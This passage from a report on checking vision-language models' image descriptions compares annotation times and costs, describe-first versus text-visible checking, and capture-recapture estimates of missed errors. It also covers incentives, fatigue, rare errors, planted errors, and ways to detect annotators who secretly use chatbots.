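Times for describing an image also vary widely. In *Connecting Vision and Language with Localized Narratives* (2019), annotators described each image aloud while moving a mouse pointer over the things they mentioned, then typed out the recording. In an experiment for *CoTalk*, eight experienced annotators described images, half of them by speaking and half by typing. Annotators for *ImageInWords* (Garg, Burns and colleagues, 2024) produced much longer descriptions by correcting and extending a model's draft.

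| Task | Average time per image |
|---|---|
| Judging a short answer with the answer in view (*DreamRealm*) | 7 seconds |
| Speaking a description of about 40 words (*Localized Narratives*) | 40 seconds |
| Typing out that recording | 104 seconds |
| Speaking a detailed description (*CoTalk*) | 117 seconds |
| Typing a detailed description (*CoTalk*) | 199 seconds |
| Writing about 170 words from a model's draft (Garg and colleagues) | about 800 seconds |

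The last figure is not for blind viewing. Garg and colleagues used drafts to save time, so writing as much from scratch might take even longer. Onoe, Rane and colleagues (2024) give no times in *DOCCI*, but they found in pilot studies that writing a detailed description from scratch tired even expert annotators. They therefore split the work into three stages, in which annotators noted the main objects, turned the notes into a draft and then filled in what the draft had missed.

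Speaking is the easiest way to save time. In the *CoTalk* experiment, people who spoke finished sooner than people who typed and recorded more details per image (47 against 33). They recorded one detail every 2.5 seconds, while those who typed recorded one every six. In *Localized Narratives*, most of the time went on typing out the recordings, which software can now do. A transcript is still better than a recording for whoever compares the description with the model's text. In another *CoTalk* test, people who read a description took 55 seconds to answer questions about it and got them all right, while people who listened took 70 seconds and got 94% right.

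A spoken description like those in *CoTalk* costs about 32 cents and a typed one about 55 cents at $10 an hour, the rate that the video-captioning benchmark *CapRiCorn-1K* (2026) paid its annotators. Comparing the description with the model's text adds to this cost, and checking can take longer than writing. *Towards Video Thinking Test* (2025) allows half an hour to write a question about a video with its answer and an explanation, then 18 minutes for each of two people to review it, or 36 minutes in total. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators took about three minutes to judge one written claim, but they had up to ten web pages to look through, so checking a claim against a photograph should be faster.

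A fixed form can limit the extra time, as in the dog X-ray study by Fogliato and colleagues, where answering first added almost no time on average.

### What one more error costs

Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes 1,000 descriptions containing 200 false claims. Annotators who see the text from the start take two minutes per description and catch half of the false claims. Annotators who describe the image first take five minutes and catch 65%.

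| Method | Total minutes | False claims caught | Minutes per false claim caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One text-visible checker | 2,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Describe-first protocol | 5,000 | 130 | 38 |
| Two text-visible checkers whose misses are unrelated | 4,000 | 150 | 27 |
| Two text-visible checkers who miss the same claims | 4,000 | 100 | 40 |

The average of 38 minutes makes describing first look cheaper than it is. The project spends an extra 3,000 minutes to catch 30 more false claims, so each of those costs 100 minutes, or about $17 at $10 an hour. In general, if describing first adds $t$ minutes per description and raises the share of false claims caught from $a$ to $b$, and each description contains $d$ false claims on average, then

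$$\text{minutes per additional false claim caught} = \frac{t}{d(b-a)}$$

If every description contained two false claims, as in the kitchen example, the extra time per false claim caught would fall from 100 minutes to 10. The extra time per catch is therefore highest for the most accurate models.

The project could instead spend the 3,000 minutes on more text-visible checking, which is enough time to check every description a second time and half of them a third time. This would catch about 62 more false claims, twice as many as describing first, if the checkers' misses were unrelated, but none if they all missed the same ones. The second check alone takes 2,000 minutes, so it catches more false claims per minute than describing first if it finds more than 20 of the 100 that the first checker missed.

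It is hard to guess which side of that line a real project would fall on. In the death-certificate study, clerks working independently still chose the same wrong code in about a quarter of the errors that experts found, and two people who have both read "toaster" have more reason to make the same mistake. The example also counts only false claims, although describing first can expose omissions too.

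Finding an error costs much more when errors are rare. Of the captions that Wang and colleagues collected for film posters, 90% had errors, and at their prices each marked error cost about 6 yuan. For everyday photographs, only 26% of the captions had errors, and each marked error cost about 39 yuan. *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure, dividing the whole cost of a search by the number of suitable videos found. With its best filter, this came to 73 cents per suitable video, assuming that people earned $8 an hour and took three minutes to check each video. Projects that compare ways of checking a model could easily report the cost per error found.

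Whether $17 is too much depends on where the error would end up. One false caption among hundreds of thousands in a training set probably does less than $17 of harm, but a false statement in a benchmark's official answers can lower the score of every model that answers correctly.

### Blind checks on a random sample

It is cheaper to keep checking every description with the model's text visible and have other people check a random sample blind, to estimate how many errors the routine check misses.

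Suppose that routine checking finds 40 false claims in the sample and blind checking finds 50, with 25 on both lists. Routine checking found half of the errors on the blind list. If it also found half of all the errors, its 40 must be half of a total of 80. This method is called capture–recapture, because ecologists use it to estimate animal populations from the share of tagged animals they catch again. If the two checks find $n_1$ and $n_2$ errors, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

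$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{40 \times 50}{25} = 80$$

The two lists contain 65 different errors between them, so about 15 escaped both checks.

The estimate assumes that the two checks are independent, meaning that routine checking is equally likely to find an error whether or not the blind check found it. This assumption fails if some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose there are 100 errors, half of them easy and half hard. Routine checking catches 70% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and blind checking catches 80% and 20%. The checks still find 40 and 50 errors, but they now have 29 in common, and the formula gives 69 instead of 100 because both checks tend to find the same easy errors.

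The estimate can also be too high if the two methods are good at catching different errors, because their lists then overlap less. A describer who never mentions the dark corner will not expose the toaster error, but a checker who can see the text might look there and catch it. A describer who counts the chairs may expose an error that someone reading "four" would accept. Having the blind checkers answer neutral questions about every claim would reduce this problem, because both checks would then cover the same claims. Some errors would still be hard for both methods to catch, so it would be safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

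Someone also has to confirm that every error on either list is real. A false alarm usually appears on only one list, so it makes the total look larger without adding to the overlap.

Chance also affects the estimate: with 40, 50 and 25, the usual formula for sampling error gives a range of roughly 67 to 92, even if the checks are independent. At one false claim for every five descriptions, as in the example above, a project would need a sample of about 400 descriptions to contain 80 errors. At five minutes each, that takes 2,000 minutes, as long as the whole routine check, but the project does not have to repeat it for every new batch from the same model. Captions in *DetailVerifyBench* had 1.7 errors each on average, so fewer than 50 captions like those would be enough.

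Projects often recheck a sample of labels, but usually with the text in view. Saito and colleagues re-examined 539 sentences from 100 images and judged 97% of their annotators' labels correct. They apparently read each sentence as they looked at the image, so wording that misled the annotators could have misled them too. The 3% of labels they judged wrong could still matter, because the annotators had found errors in only 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences. If most of those wrong labels were missed errors, the true error rate would be considerably higher.

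*DreamRealm* checked 10% of its data a second time and gave all of an annotator's work to someone else if the sample failed. Garg and colleagues warn that annotators may rely too heavily on a model's draft. They suggest measuring this bias by having people write some descriptions without a draft, which is closer to a blind audit.

### Extra work for disagreeing

People may avoid the answer that takes more work. Beck and colleagues tested this by having 2,784 online workers each check ten greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted the errors. Workers saw each figure above its table and marked it correct or incorrect. Some randomly chosen workers also had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect.

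Workers who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). Accuracy no longer differed once Beck and colleagues controlled for the workers' backgrounds, attitudes and time on the task.

For a project looking for errors, the wrong figures that people accepted matter more than overall accuracy. Beck and colleagues scored each worker on seven figures, four of them wrong. If a kitchen description had eight true claims and two false ones, annotators' reluctance to reject anything would raise their accuracy even more, but they would also accept more of the false claims.

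Two other changes made no clear difference. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers did not improve accuracy, perhaps because it was small (£0.75) or because people were already doing their best. It also did not matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. Workers who had expressed sceptical views of AI in a survey a week earlier accepted fewer wrong figures, but also rejected more right ones. The kind of error mattered most. Workers caught 82% of figures with altered digits, about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell and only 31% of those that broke the task's rules about what counted.

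Everyone in the experiment saw the figure attributed to an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether workers would have done better without that figure. The task also involved numbers in tables, where workers could usually copy the right answer. But the main finding suggests that, with any checking form, annotators have a reason to agree with the model if only disagreement creates more work.

A describe-first protocol can discourage precise descriptions without anyone noticing. Suppose the software asks for a written explanation whenever an annotator's description conflicts with the model's text. An annotator who writes "three chairs" is more likely to have to explain than one who writes "some chairs". Over a few hundred images, annotators could learn to write vague descriptions, which expose few errors.

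Beck and colleagues recommend having one group of people judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects. A project could also require the same work whether or not annotators agree with the model, for example by having them click on every chair in the photograph. Deitke and colleagues collected 2.3 million sets of points this way for Molmo, and found clicking much faster than drawing boxes around objects.

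Pay can counteract the incentive too. Wang and colleagues paid annotators more when a caption had errors, to encourage thorough checking, but an annotator could earn the extra five yuan by changing a word that was right. Annotators in their project cross-checked one another's work, and any batch that was less than 97% correct went back for revision. *CapRiCorn-1K* paid annotators for their time instead of the number of videos, so that nobody gained by rushing.

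### Fatigue and rare errors

*CoTalk* provides a little evidence that annotators slow down and record less during a session. Newcomers described images in four rounds of about ten minutes each. They were slow in the first round, reached 0.46 details per second in the second, and fell to 0.25 in the fourth. The average number of details per image also fell, from 36 in the second round to 30 in the fourth. The researchers suggest fatigue, but the four rounds covered only 27 images, so a few awkward ones could account for the drop.

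Trained readers may stay careful for longer. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of breast screening with almost 1.2 million women in England. Two people read each batch of mammograms, and in half of the trial the second reader worked through the batch in the opposite order. If readers became less careful towards the end, opposite orders should have caught more cancers, because the two readers would have been tired when reading different women's mammograms. The detection rates were almost identical, at 0.88% and 0.87%. However, a typical batch had only about 35 cases, and deciding whether a mammogram looks suspicious is less work than describing a photo.

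The rarity of errors may be a bigger problem than annotators' tiredness. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, people gave up searching sooner and missed 30%.

This is a problem for text-visible checking, because false claims become rarer as models improve. Describing first might help, since annotators record what is there, such as the number of chairs, whether or not the model has made a mistake, instead of searching for a rare error. But the effect could return when they compare their descriptions with the model's text, if most of them match. An experiment on finding tools doesn't directly establish either possibility.

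Projects can plant errors to make them less rare and to check whether annotators are still paying attention. Wang and colleagues developed a way to make planted errors hard to spot. One language model changes details in a correct caption, and another tries to find the changes without seeing the image. Any errors it finds are too obvious, so the first model tries again. After two rounds, annotators should need to look at the image to detect the remaining errors.

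Even these planted errors were much easier to locate than real ones for the vision-language models that Wang and colleagues tested. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.64 out of 1 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones. If people show a similar gap, an annotator who catches 90% of the planted errors may catch far fewer of the model's own. The tested models ranked in much the same order on both kinds of error, so planted errors may still be useful for comparing annotators with one another, or for comparing one annotator's work at the start and end of a shift.

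Short descriptions are another warning sign. Onoe and colleagues checked the shortest 10% of their descriptions for missing details and had annotators rewrite those that fell short. A minimum length is easier to enforce but achieves less. According to Cen and colleagues, the software for an older video dataset, ActivityNet Captions, required at least three sentences of five words each. They scored its captions 1.5 out of 5 for describing the people and objects in the videos, although the dataset was mainly about actions. For a describe-first protocol, the number of specific facts would be a better measure than length, because a detail such as "three chairs" can contradict the model's text, unlike a long sentence about a cosy atmosphere.

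### When a chatbot writes the description

An annotator who is tired or in a hurry can have a chatbot describe the image. The project then pays for an independent description but gets a second model's answer, which may contain the same mistakes as the first.

The best-known evidence that annotators use language models to do their work is from 2023 and concerns text. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked online workers to summarise research abstracts, and estimated from the workers' keystrokes and wording that 33% to 46% had used a language model. In a follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% did so when given no instructions about language models. Asking workers not to use them and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste,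 cut this by about half. These figures are too old to show how common the practice is now. Chatbots have since become much better at describing images, so annotators are probably more tempted to use them.

Annotators can get around disabled copy and paste by photographing the screen with a phone. Deitke and colleagues used recorded speech for this reason. Speech is harder to fake, but an annotator can still read a chatbot's description aloud. The transcript is another weak point. *DenseAnnotate* (2025), a tool for collecting spoken descriptions of at least 60 seconds, lets annotators edit the transcript to fix typing errors. A project that allows this should keep the recording and check that the edited text still matches it.

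Asking people to point as they speak makes cheating more work. In *Localized Narratives*, annotators moved the mouse pointer over each object as they described it. An annotator reading from a phone would have to do the same, finding each object in the image at the right moment. *DenseAnnotate* has people mark and label at least five objects in each image, which serves a similar purpose if the marks have to match the description.

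A project could also include some images that people find easy but that popular chatbots consistently get wrong in the same way. An annotator who repeats a chatbot's particular mistakes on many of these images is probably using it, and someone should listen to the recordings before relying on the descriptions. A single wrong count isn't proof, since people miscount too.
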